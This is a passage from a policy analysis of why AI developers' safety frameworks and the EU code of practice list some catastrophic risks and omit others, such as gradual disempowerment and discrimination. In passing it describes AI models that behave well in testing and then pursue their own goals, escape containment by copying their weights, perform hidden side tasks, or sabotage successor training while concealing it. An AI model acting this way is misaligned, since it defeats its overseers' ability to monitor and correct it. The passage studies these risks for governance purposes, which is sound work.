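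Four months earlier, Shevlane and colleagues had excluded structural risks for a reason much closer to measurability. They wrote that model evaluation "sheds less light on these risks" because the risks depend heavily on factors outside the model. A paper about model evaluation would naturally leave out whatever model evaluation can't reveal, so the exclusion doesn't show that they thought companies should ignore structural risks. But several of them worked at companies that soon wrote frameworks built around model evaluation.

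Indirect harms are usually also hard to measure, so one way to separate these two reasons is to look for risks that are direct but hard to measure, or indirect but easy to measure. A model that behaves well during testing and then pursues its own goals would cause harm directly, but it is very hard to test for. Shevlane and colleagues expected tests of a model's intentions to be the hardest kind to build, but still included such models in their paper's scope. Statisticians can measure a fall in workers' share of national income well, but AI would cause it indirectly, through the decisions of many firms. No framework compared here has a threshold for it. Both cases suggest that directness matters more than measurability, but they are only two cases, and a defender of the measurability explanation could say that developers never meant measurement to include statistics about a whole economy.

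Directness also affects what a company can do about a risk. Every threshold in these frameworks leads to safeguards or other steps that the developer takes itself. One company can take such steps against biological weapons, although a competitor with weaker safeguards could undo part of the benefit. It is much harder to see what one company should do about AI replacing accountants, because if its model refused to do accounting, employers would buy another company's. Neither Meta nor the Frontier Model Forum includes a workable safeguard among its selection criteria, so the idea that this affected selection is an inference from how the frameworks operate. If it is correct, a perfect measure of structural risk wouldn't have been enough to get that risk onto the list.

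### Gradual disempowerment under OpenAI's criteria

At first sight, gradual disempowerment meets most of OpenAI's five criteria and fails on measurability. Working through an example makes the result less clear.

In a hypothetical country, AI takes over most paid work and much of the civil service over the next twenty years. The government gradually comes to depend on a few companies that run the AI for most of its revenue. Elections continue, but politicians have less and less reason to care what voters want. Nobody dies as a result, and the economy grows.

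OpenAI lists measurability as its second criterion and severity as its third, but in practice someone has to decide what counts as severe first, because a path to harm counts as plausible only if the harm is severe, and a test counts only if it tracks the potential for that harm. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set the threshold high so that the most severe risks would get the attention they deserve.

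The imagined country has no deaths or injuries, and the economic damage is unclear. Suppose that wages fall by $500 billion a year while profits rise by $700 billion. The country as a whole is $200 billion a year richer, and OpenAI's definition doesn't settle whether the workers' loss counts as damage when another group gains more. If only net losses count, this case isn't severe enough to qualify, whether or not the risk is measurable.

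People's loss of influence could still lead to deaths. A government that no longer needs its people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers has less reason to keep them fed, healthy and safe, and without influence they would struggle to make it change course. OpenAI requires a plausible threat model for severe harm, but it doesn't require the harm to come soon after the first step. A critic could answer that this path is long and speculative, and that voters, courts or a new government might intervene at many points along it.

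But companies have accepted indirect paths elsewhere. In the second version of its framework, Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow once an AI system stopped performing as intended. It doesn't try to list the catastrophes that loss of control might cause, many of which it thinks nobody could reasonably foresee. In its discussion of AI self-improvement, OpenAI warns that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences" and could outpace its ability to oversee its models, but it doesn't explain how thousands of people would die. If losing control of AI systems can count as severe because of what might follow, losing control of governments and economies could reasonably count too.

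The definition of severity is also a choice. Shevlane and colleagues defined extreme harm to include many thousands of deaths, enormous economic damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order, and gave the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments as one example. By their definition, the imagined country clearly suffers an extreme harm. OpenAI's definition covers only deaths, injuries and economic damage. The company may have been following the emergency planners, or it may have wanted harms that people can count. If it wanted harms it could count, measurability helped to exclude gradual disempowerment after all, through the definition of severity.

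The risk probably meets the net new criterion, because nobody could have replaced most of a country's workers and officials with the tools available in 2021. People have lost political influence without AI, for example when a government funded by oil revenue depends less on taxpayers, but OpenAI takes the scale of the outcome into account.

The last criterion is harder to apply. The harm isn't immediate, so it has to be irremediable to qualify. In the early years, the imagined country could tax the AI companies heavily, break up the largest ones or keep people in important public jobs. Later it might not be able to, because the people whose approval it needed would depend on the companies. The risk meets the criterion if the process has a point of no return, and nobody knows where that point would be.

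Gradual disempowerment is harder to measure than self-improvement. A developer could test whether a model can do the work of an accountant or a civil servant, but the results wouldn't closely track the danger, because two countries could use the same model and end up very differently. One might share the profits widely and keep its officials answerable to voters, while the other might do neither. OpenAI can test for self-improvement more directly by giving a model research tasks and seeing how much faster OpenAI's own researchers work. If OpenAI judged the severity of gradual disempowerment as generously as it judges that of self-improvement, measurability would again be the main obstacle. Under a strict reading of OpenAI's definition, gradual disempowerment would fail on severity, but self-improvement might fail too.

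## Risks that companies added, demoted or dropped

Both explanations fit most of the original list, because weapons and cyberattacks are grave, familiar to governments and at least partly testable. Changes to the lists are better evidence, because outsiders can usually check which tests existed when a company added or dropped a risk, and the company often gives a reason. If measurability explains the lists, companies should add or drop risks as the tests change, but if severity and security precedent explain them, companies should keep grave, familiar risks even where the tests are poor.

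OpenAI changed several entries in its April 2025 revision and gave reasons. It removed persuasion, moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to its Research Categories, and split up an older category called Model Autonomy. From that category, AI self-improvement became its own Tracked Category, and autonomous replication and long-range autonomy became Research Categories.

### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's list

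OpenAI had tracked persuasion since its draft framework of December 2023. The highest risk level, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, applied to a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

The company already had tests for this category. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for its o1 model described one based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Models wrote replies to the posts, OpenAI mixed these with replies from human users, and people rated how persuasive each one was. o1 scored at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of the human writers. OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk "medium" because it did not outperform the best of them. Another test, MakeMePay, needed no human raters, because one model played a con artist and tried to talk a second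 model into handing over money.

Academics had also run trials with real people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had about 2,200 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Larger experiments followed soon after OpenAI's decision. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 different models. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the study found that models persuaded people mainly by supplying many facts, and that personalising the message or using a larger model mattered less. Lin and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments about candidates in the United States, Canada and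 Poland. In the American experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. These results came too late to affect OpenAI's decision, but they show that persuasion was becoming easier to measure at about the time OpenAI stopped tracking it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria, which it tied to its definition of severe harm, and that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It didn't cite a lack of tests. It planned to manage the risk in other ways. Its rules already banned the use of its products to manipulate political views, it investigated influence operations, and it supported state laws on labelling the origin of AI-made content.

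Severity therefore predicts this change better than measurability does. Measurability could still explain it if the existing tests measured the ability to persuade well but the danger badly. OpenAI requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and winning an argument on Reddit is very different from stealing an election. But OpenAI cited its definition of severe harm, not this weakness in its tests.

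The remark about societal solutions is a less convincing reason for dropping the category. Biological and cyber threats also need such solutions, and OpenAI calls for better pandemic preparedness and better cyberdefence policies in its table of safeguards. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the need for a response from society doesn't excuse OpenAI from acting too. The old top level also makes it harder to believe that persuasion could never cause severe harm. If a model could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, it could presumably persuade some people with access to dangerous materials or military systems. Today's models are much less persuasive than that, but OpenAI writes thresholds for future models in other categories.

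Meta has no entry for political manipulation, but it lists large-scale fraud under cybersecurity, including "pig butchering", in which a scammer builds a victim's trust over weeks before taking their money. A model running this scam would need many of the persuasive skills used in political manipulation. The main difference is that fraud losses are measured in dollars, which makes it much easier to say when the harm is catastrophic.

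### Nuclear weapons and the limits of secrecy

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the view that severity and precedent decide which risks companies list, because OpenAI demoted them despite both. It explained that the basics of weapon design are public but much of the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. That difficulty helped keep nuclear risks off the main list, even though OpenAI expected them to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and prioritized them in its research for that reason.

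But OpenAI also gave a reason unrelated to tests. Anyone trying to build a nuclear weapon also needs fissile material and specialised equipment, so even a model that explained every step might add little to the danger. Meta goes further and treats access to materials, not expert knowledge, as the main bottleneck. In April 2026 it put nuclear and radiological threats among its "emerging" outcomes, outside its thresholds. If Meta is right, companies could reasonably leave nuclear weapons off their lists even with perfect tests.

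Both reasons fit radiological weapons less well. A dirty bomb spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, so it doesn't need a classified design or fissile material. Lower severity seems a better explanation for radiological weapons, although OpenAI handled them together with nuclear weapons and didn't give a separate reason.

Companies also disagree about how to handle risks they can't fully test. Google DeepMind still sets a threshold for all CBRN weapons. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from its framework in February 2026 without explaining why, according to GovAI. Nuclear weapons reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's legal compliance document of May 2026, but the document's two higher CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI could name the whole category for legal purposes without being able to measure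 all of it.

### Self-improvement moves up and replication moves down

Autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, was among the first risks on the list to be tested. But OpenAI demoted it in 2025 because the threat models for it were not mature enough for a Tracked Category.

OpenAI's definition of replication risk covers only severe harm that a model causes without using any capability that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. If an escaped model attacked a power grid, the danger would mostly belong under cyber offence. It is harder to explain how replication alone would kill thousands of people. This helps explain why researchers could measure whether a model copied itself but had no clear account of which score should worry them.

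Anthropic had made a similar change six months earlier. In October 2024, it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint, which leads to more testing and faster work on safeguards but doesn't automatically require stronger ones. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that models with these abilities, at the levels it first considered, wouldn't need its next level of protection. Replication probably made the list in 2023 partly because a test for it existed, but Anthropic removed it because it had thought more closely about the harm, so measurability explains only the addition.

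By contrast, both companies gave AI self-improvement more prominence. Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in the same October 2024 revision, because rapid progress might outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category because the risk was plausible, new and possibly irremediable, and because it already used separate evaluations to measure it. Measurability and severity both fit this case, since the companies had some tests and the possible harm was extreme. Security precedent explains it poorly, because no government had a history of guarding against software that improves itself.

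OpenAI's new category includes a condition that can't be tested in a model. A model reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI would have to check the second condition against records of its own progress, and could confirm it only after the speed-up had begun. So OpenAI was willing to list a risk with a lagging, company-wide measure when it thought the stakes were high enough.

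### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind added its threshold for manipulation that could cause severe harm in high-stakes settings. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says the threshold builds on the company's earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people. The company also promised further work to understand and measure the risk, which suggests it didn't consider the measurement problem solved.

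The company's main public evidence came later. It reported some results when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Akbulut and colleagues published the full method in March 2026. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Each participant first rated a belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. A control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the researchers could measure how much more a conversation changes people's minds than one-sided text does. The model had a hidden goal in both versions of the conversation. The researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics in one version, and not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation in the other. Afterwards participants rated their belief again and could act on it, once by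 committing to something in principle and once with money, such as a simulated investment in the finance studies.

The model changed both beliefs and behaviour. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that it had the least success with health topics and that results differed between countries. The model used manipulative tactics most often when the researchers told it to, but using them more often didn't consistently make it more successful.

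Because manipulative tactics don't reliably predict success, a developer can't count them in transcripts as a substitute for testing with human volunteers. It may have to run new trials for each subject and country, which is hard to do before every release. The trials also measure much smaller effects than the threshold describes, because researchers can't ethically cause severe harm to volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues measured minor effects partly because small harms to individuals might add up to a large harm to society. Their measure of success also counts honest persuasion, because it records whether people changed their minds, not whether the model tricked them.

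This case only partly supports the measurability explanation. Google DeepMind had a research programme and good reason to expect better tests, but it listed manipulation as a risk before it had published a test of this kind. Severity and precedent explain the decision less well. Google DeepMind notes that the harm would unfold more slowly than other harms and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. One might give similar reasons for leaving manipulation out, but the company kept the threshold and used these points to argue against security measures that would hold back innovation.

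The company may also have had a legal reason to add harmful manipulation as a risk. The EU's code of practice, which names it, had come out two months earlier. Flynn and colleagues don't mention the code, so its influence is a guess, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the addition to better tests alone.

OpenAI's legal document gives clearer evidence that rules can put a risk on a list. It includes harmful manipulation, even though OpenAI is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess it. For the other three categories, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm. OpenAI thinks that watching for influence operations after release may work better than testing models beforehand. The document also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. This makes it easier for manipulation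 to qualify, but the more obvious reason it was included is that OpenAI wrote the document to satisfy regulators.

### Meta adds loss of control

Meta's addition of loss of control in April 2026 is the example that best supports the measurability explanation. Meta limited the new entry to failures of pre-release testing and of monitoring during use, because such failures could be catastrophic and the paths to them were "identifiable and measurable". It now tests, for example, whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without doing worse at its main one.

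Meta also described two possible failures that it left off its list for now. One is that a model escapes containment, perhaps by copying its own weights to another computer. The other is that people could gradually lose the ability to oversee AI and step in when it fails, as society relies on it more, people's own skills fade and its work becomes too complex for them to check. This is quite close to gradual disempowerment. Meta considers this second failure potentially as important as those it listed, but thinks it first needs further research and new kinds of evaluation and monitoring.

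This is the most direct evidence that measurement problems keep a structural risk off a company's list. It isn't conclusive, because Meta cites immature threat models as well as immature tests. Meta also generally leaves gradual harms to its other safety processes, so a good test might not be enough to get the risk listed.

Meta treated "physical autonomy" in a similar way. In its example, AI directs a swarm of commercial drones to kill people or destroy infrastructure far more easily than human operators could. The harm would be immediate and lethal, and armies already worry about drones, so severity, speed and precedent are all reasons to list it. Meta has not listed it because it considers existing evaluation methods too new. It suggests starting with a simple test of whether a model can fly a simulated drone from down the street to a particular piece of furniture inside a house. If Meta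 adds this risk once such a test works, that will be good evidence for the measurability explanation.

Other things changed between Meta's two versions, however. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that evade their developers' control. Meta also changed what happens when a model reaches the critical level. The 2025 version required development to stop, but Meta now allows it to continue if adequate safeguards are in place and Meta has checked that they work. This may have made Meta more willing to add a hard-to-assess risk, though Meta doesn't give this as a reason.

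### Anthropic drops cyber offence

Cyber offence at Anthropic fits neither explanation. It was never a full category with its own threshold in the company's policy, but earlier versions listed it as a capability under active assessment. The February 2026 rewrite removed those references. By then developers had many tests for cyber offence, the possible damage was large, and security agencies had worked on the problem for decades. GovAI found no stated reason for the removal and suggested that Anthropic may have come to see a catastrophe from cyberattacks as unlikely.

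That suggestion seems inconsistent with what Anthropic has published elsewhere. According to Anthropic's announcement, the separate framework it wrote to comply with SB 53 covers cyber offence and nuclear threats. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law requiring developers to test for four categories of catastrophic risk, including offensive cyber operations, so it evidently thinks cyberattacks belong in such a law. More likely, Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to cover less. It writes that it aims to keep that policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and to deal with other legal duties in separate documents. That would be a judgement about priorities, in which tests played little part.

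The same rewrite added "high-stakes sabotage", the risk that a model with access to important systems might, for instance, tamper with the training of its successors. This risk is hard to test for, because a model capable of it might also hide it. Anthropic had already been loosening the link between thresholds and fixed tests. In October 2024, it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that its models were far enough from a threshold. In 2026, it conceded that it couldn't say in much detail which evaluations would settle whether a model had crossed one.

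If companies had left out structural risks mainly because they needed fixed tests, this loosening should have led them to add some. It had only a slight effect. Anthropic's threshold for automated research now mentions the global balance of power, but the company added no entry for people losing their influence over governments or the economy.

Anthropic has also kept the research threshold despite serious trouble defining it. It revised the wording in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was whether to count cases where AI sped up research but other factors slowed it, leaving overall progress unchanged. Anthropic decided not to count them. A company that cared mainly about measurability might have dropped the threshold or replaced it with one that was easier to measure. Anthropic kept it because it wanted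 to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it apparently preferred a poor measure to none.

### What the cases can support

The table compares ten of these changes with what each explanation would predict. "Partly" means the explanation fits some features of the case but not others.

| Risk and company | Did tests exist? | Listed afterwards? | Does measurability predict this? | Do severity, speed and precedent predict this? |
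|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, but far removed from severe harm | No | No, unless tests must closely track severe harm | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological, OpenAI, 2025 | Limited by secrecy | Research Category only | Yes | No |
| Autonomous replication, OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | Research Category only | No | Partly: no precedent and an unclear path to harm |
| AI self-improvement, OpenAI, 2025 | Some | Yes | Yes | Partly: severe but without precedent |
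| Harmful manipulation, Google DeepMind, 2025 | Early ones | Yes, as exploratory | Partly | No |
| Loss of control, Meta, 2026 | Early ones | Yes | Yes | Partly: severe, but this doesn't explain the timing |
| Physical autonomy, Meta, 2026 | Hardly any | No | Yes | No |
| Nuclear and radiological, Anthropic, 2026 | Limited by secrecy | No | Yes | No |
| Cyber offence, Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
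| High-stakes sabotage, Anthropic, 2026 | Early ones | Yes | Partly | Partly: severe but without precedent |

Measurability has five clear successes and the rival explanation has one, but this count exaggerates measurability's lead. The difficulty of getting materials could explain both nuclear cases equally well, and Anthropic never gave a reason for its nuclear decision. The rival explanation is also harder to satisfy, because severity, speed and precedent must all fit. Severity alone would do better, because it would predict the additions of self-improvement, loss of control and sabotage, but it would still fail on nuclear weapons, physical autonomy and Anthropic's cyber decision.

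The ten cases are also not independent. Four come from a single OpenAI document, and OpenAI took most of its criteria from Meta. The companies read each other's frameworks, belong to the same industry association and face the same new laws. If one company's reasoning spreads to the others, several matching decisions may be little more than one piece of evidence. Whether tests existed for a risk is also a matter of judgement, since almost any risk has some test and none has a perfect one. A company's stated reason may also not be its real one. OpenAI sells a product that millions of people use for advice and conversation, so it had a commercial reason to avoid a persuasion threshold that might restrict that product. There is no public evidence that this affected the decision, but it can't be ruled out.

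Comparing how companies treat the same risk avoids some of these problems, because they can all read the same published research. Yet each of the four companies treats nuclear weapons differently, and only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation in its main framework. Private tests may explain some of these differences, but probably not all. Companies seem to weigh the same evidence differently, which counts against the claim that measurability is the main cause but is consistent with the weaker claim that a better test makes a risk more likely to count as catastrophic.

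The manipulation study is a small test of that claim. In March 2026, King announced that Google DeepMind was releasing all the materials needed to repeat it, which made the risk easier for every other developer to measure. Three weeks later, the company published a new version of its framework and still called its manipulation threshold exploratory. Meta updated its framework in April and Anthropic in July, and neither added the risk. A few months may be too short for a new method to spread, and the study left doubts about how well the method tracks severe harm.

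OpenAI's next revision, which it announced in August, should be more informative. If the company restores persuasion to its Tracked Categories and cites better trials, that would be the clearest support so far for the measurability explanation. If manipulation remains only in the document OpenAI wrote for regulators, that would suggest legal pressure matters more than tests.

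## How the European code links listed risks to measurable tiers

Companies rarely explain how much the available tests influenced their choice of risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes the connection easier to study, because it states which risks developers must list and what they must be able to measure about each one. The European Commission published the final version in July 2025, after independent experts had written three public drafts. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the drafters expected it to apply to about five to 15 companies.

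### What Measure 4.1 requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires every company that signs the chapter to address four "specified" risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other systemic risks its model could create, beginning with the broad categories of risk to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios for how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

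Under Measure 4.1, the company then explains how it will decide whether each risk is acceptable. It normally does this by defining levels of risk from a model, which the code calls systemic risk tiers. The company must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may also include the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For cyber offence, a company might define a lower tier for a model that speeds up a skilled attacker's work and a higher tier for a model that breaks into well-defended networks unaided. If its model had reached only the lower tier, the higher tier would still meet the requirement for an unreached one.

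A tier is supposed to represent a level of risk, but companies describe it mainly by capability, so the code uses capability as a proxy for risk, much as the company frameworks do. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included a promise to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics", so the drafters presumably considered this proxy necessary.

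Under Measure 4.1, a company may also use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable for a risk, but only if the risk is not one of the four specified ones. For example, a company worried that its model will concentrate economic power in a few firms could argue that no level of ability marks the point where this becomes dangerous, and propose a yearly review by outside economists instead. It couldn't make the same argument about loss of control, which is one of the four, however hard it found the tiers to define.

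The company applies its criteria with a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model or safeguards fail. It may proceed with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add protections, restrict or withhold the model, and assess the risks again.

### Did the tiers shape the list?

The exception suggests that the drafters thought some risks don't suit tiers. They allowed no exception for the four specified risks, so they may have believed tiers suit all four, and may have specified those risks partly for that reason. This would support the measurability explanation.

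But the wording also fits the opposite order, in which the drafters chose the four risks on other grounds and then required companies to measure them. The code allows other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four specified risks. Drafters who were confident that tiers suited all four would not have needed that restriction. They apparently added it because a company might otherwise call tiers unsuitable for, say, loss of control and avoid the requirement. This is only modest evidence, since drafters often rule out things that nobody was likely to try.

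The list and the tiers may also fit each other because both follow from the AI Act, in which case neither determined the other. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under this definition, a risk that arises from advanced capabilities is eligible for the list, and it is also the easiest kind for a company to describe in capability tiers.

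### The marks of a systemic risk

Appendix 1 of the code takes three essential characteristics of a systemic risk from the Act: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it significantly affects the EU market, and its effects can spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model. The appendix adds six characteristics that count in favour of treating a risk as systemic: it increases with the model's capabilities, increases with the model's reach, develops faster than people can respond, sets off other risks, is difficult to reverse, or allows a few people or events to do disproportionate harm.

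The code's drafters do not cite measurability as a reason for listing a risk. They also appeal to the precautionary principle for risks that nobody can yet fully assess because good data are lacking, so they clearly didn't think a risk had to be well measured before it deserved attention. They also say that the list of specified risks takes account of international approaches. This evidence seems to support the explanation based on severity and precedent much more than the one based on measurability.

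The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists the considerations its drafters used to choose which risks to include. These included speed, irreversibility and recognition in major international frameworks. The drafters also considered whether "assessment methods exist or can reasonably be developed", whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess the risk, and whether companies or researchers had already shown that they could assess parts of it. Measurability was therefore one of the drafters' stated reasons in December 2024, but the final appendix omits it.

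This is good evidence that measurability had some influence, but weaker evidence that it produced the list, because most of the list existed before the criteria. The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, already named six risks, and the drafters asked the public which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic. A month later they had criteria and almost the same list. The main change was that they moved automated AI research into a broader entry on loss of human oversight. OpenAI also wrote its criteria after choosing most of its risks. The European drafters may have had similar considerations in mind from the beginning but not yet written them down.

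Gradual disempowerment would fit the criteria in the final appendix fairly well. It would probably increase with both the capabilities and the reach of AI models, it could spread from the economy to politics, and it might be very hard to reverse. However, it would be slow and would not necessarily result from the actions of a few people or from a few events. A company could also dispute whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. But when companies look for further risks, they must draw on the appendix's examples, which include risks to democratic processes and risks from concentration of power.

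A structural risk can therefore come within the code without a measurable tier, but a company has to identify it first, and a company that does so takes on extra work and might have to hold back its model. The drafts of November and December 2024 mentioned large-scale effects on "human agency", which is closer to gradual disempowerment than any of the examples in the final version, where the phrase doesn't appear.

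### How discrimination left the main list

Large-scale discrimination is a useful test because the drafters first included it in the list of risks and then removed it. The second draft gave the example of many organisations using models in high-stakes automated decisions, which could lead to illegal discrimination against large numbers of people. If thousands of employers screened applicants with the same biased model, for instance, some people might be shut out of much of the labour market.

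| Version | Risks on the main list | Where companies had to define tiers |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | For dangerous capabilities, tendencies and other sources of risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of human oversight, harmful manipulation, illegal discrimination | For every risk they identified |
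| Third draft, March 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Only for the four listed risks |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | For the four listed risks, and for any others that suit tiers |

The drafters removed discrimination from the main list in the third draft, published on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They moved it to a separate list of risks for "potential consideration", where tiers were optional. The second draft had required tiers for every identified risk, but it let companies define them by capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or the scale of a model's use. In a commentary on the third draft, the drafters explained that they had made "systemic risk tiers mandatory only for selected systemic risks", as *Human Rights are Universal, Not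 Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reports.

A lack of tests doesn't explain this change. Researchers had tested language models for racial and gender bias for years. Discrimination was on the list in December, when the drafters were already considering whether a risk could be assessed, and the tests can't have become much worse by March. CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from digital rights groups and researchers, also cites a hazard taxonomy from the engineering consortium MLCommons as proof that companies can identify such risks in practice.

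The measurability explanation is stronger if "measurable" means that someone can tie the risk to a level of capability. Discrimination comes mostly from a model's tendencies, as the second draft noted. A new model might read job applications much better than its predecessor and be either more or less biased, so it is hard to name a level of capability at which discrimination becomes a danger. Bias is easy to test for in many settings but fits badly into the capability tiers that the final code requires. However, the second draft had allowed other kinds of tier, and the drafters could have kept that option for discrimination.

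The drafters gave mostly legal reasons for moving these risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes their view that the risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the EU's data protection and platform laws. The open letter answers three more arguments for the change: that the code should follow safety frameworks many companies already use, that these risks appear more clearly in finished products than in models, and that a systemic risk must come from high-impact capabilities.

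The argument about finished products is partly about measurement. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on the employer's data, the surrounding software and how managers use the results. The developer of the underlying model may see none of this. In comments on the first draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* warned that risks with better evidence might get too few resources, or that companies might handle them badly by looking only at the model and ignoring its context.

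The argument from existing law fits poorly with the precedent explanation. Governments' long experience with weapons and cyberattacks seems to have helped those risks onto company lists, but the existence of other laws became a reason to remove discrimination. International approaches don't explain the change either. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out that the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an agreement among the G7 countries, requires developers to deal with harmful bias and discrimination, and that the AI Act's explanation of systemic risk borrows heavily from it. A defender of the precedent explanation can fairly reply that it concerns national security precedents in particular, but the drafters still did not simply follow whatever international agreements covered.

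Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair who helped draft the code, had already co-written the GovAI paper that favoured capability thresholds but warned against neglecting discrimination because it was harder to measure. But he worked mainly on how companies should govern their risks, so his part in the decision on discrimination is unclear.

### The objections and the reply

The politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected within two weeks, in a public letter to the Commission. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the politicians argued that systemic risks can come from large numbers of people and businesses using a model, not only from its high-impact capabilities. Caroli, who co-wrote that account, had helped to draft the Act as a parliamentary staff member.

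CDT makes the same point by separating the question of which models are covered from the question of which risks must be assessed. Under the Act, a developer takes on extra duties if its model is advanced or widely used enough. CDT thinks all of such a model's systemic risks should then be assessed. The third draft instead required a company to select a risk from the secondary list only if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. CDT also disputes the assumption that discrimination has nothing to do with those capabilities. It cites research finding that larger language models can show more prejudice against speakers of African American English even as they get better at understanding the dialect. If that pattern holds more widely, at least some discrimination does increase with capability, though a single finding about dialect wouldn't be enough to build a tier on.

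The critics also doubted that other laws would fill the gap. Under the Act, a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information, and it usually can't retrain the model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines, defined by their number of users. The third draft also let outside assessors examine only the risks a company had identified, so they might never examine one it had left out.

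The drafters came closest to replying in a statement they issued with the final code, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces. They wrote that the "core component" of the Act's definition is that a risk must be specific to capabilities at the frontier. They used this reading to argue that the rules should cover only a handful of companies. It would also justify removing discrimination from the list, though they did not use it for that. They also mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints without describing them.

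Both sides can cite the Act. Its definition opens with the words about high-impact capabilities, which supports the drafters. Its recital on systemic risk, a passage that explains the purpose of the rules, names harmful bias and discrimination, which supports the critics. The drafters' beliefs about the law matter more than who was right in explaining why discrimination was removed from the list. Their reading accounts for both that removal and the four risks that stayed, even if no one judged discrimination untestable.

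Political pressure may have mattered too. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop on the drafting described a need to reduce the demands on AI companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. The open letter, which Harris also signed, suggests that the drafters were under great pressure to attract as many signatures to the code as possible. These are critics' accounts of private discussions, so they deserve some caution. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that signed the letter, observed that the third draft drew largely on what companies were already doing and on voluntary international commitments.

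The code and the company frameworks both list weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. If the drafters took much of their list from those frameworks, the code is not independent evidence about why certain risks count as catastrophic.

The final version gave the critics part of what they wanted. Discrimination did not return to the main list, but companies must now consider it, along with privacy, democratic processes and other examples, when they look for further risks. Tiers are again the normal method for every risk a company identifies, except risks that tiers don't suit.

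### Harmful manipulation as the hard case

Harmful manipulation is the listed risk that the drafters are least likely to have chosen because companies tracked it or tests measured it. OpenAI still tracked persuasion when the third draft appeared and stopped a month later, but the drafters kept manipulation on the list in July. Google DeepMind didn't add its manipulation threshold until September.

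The code's entry on large-scale disinformation became narrower between the first draft and the final version. The first draft included loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", which are slow changes to a whole society that could happen without anyone trying to deceive. The final entry covers the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, particularly in conversations with several exchanges. A developer can test whether a model changes someone's mind over several exchanges, as Google DeepMind did with volunteers, but it can't test whether a single model causes a general loss of trust in newspapers.

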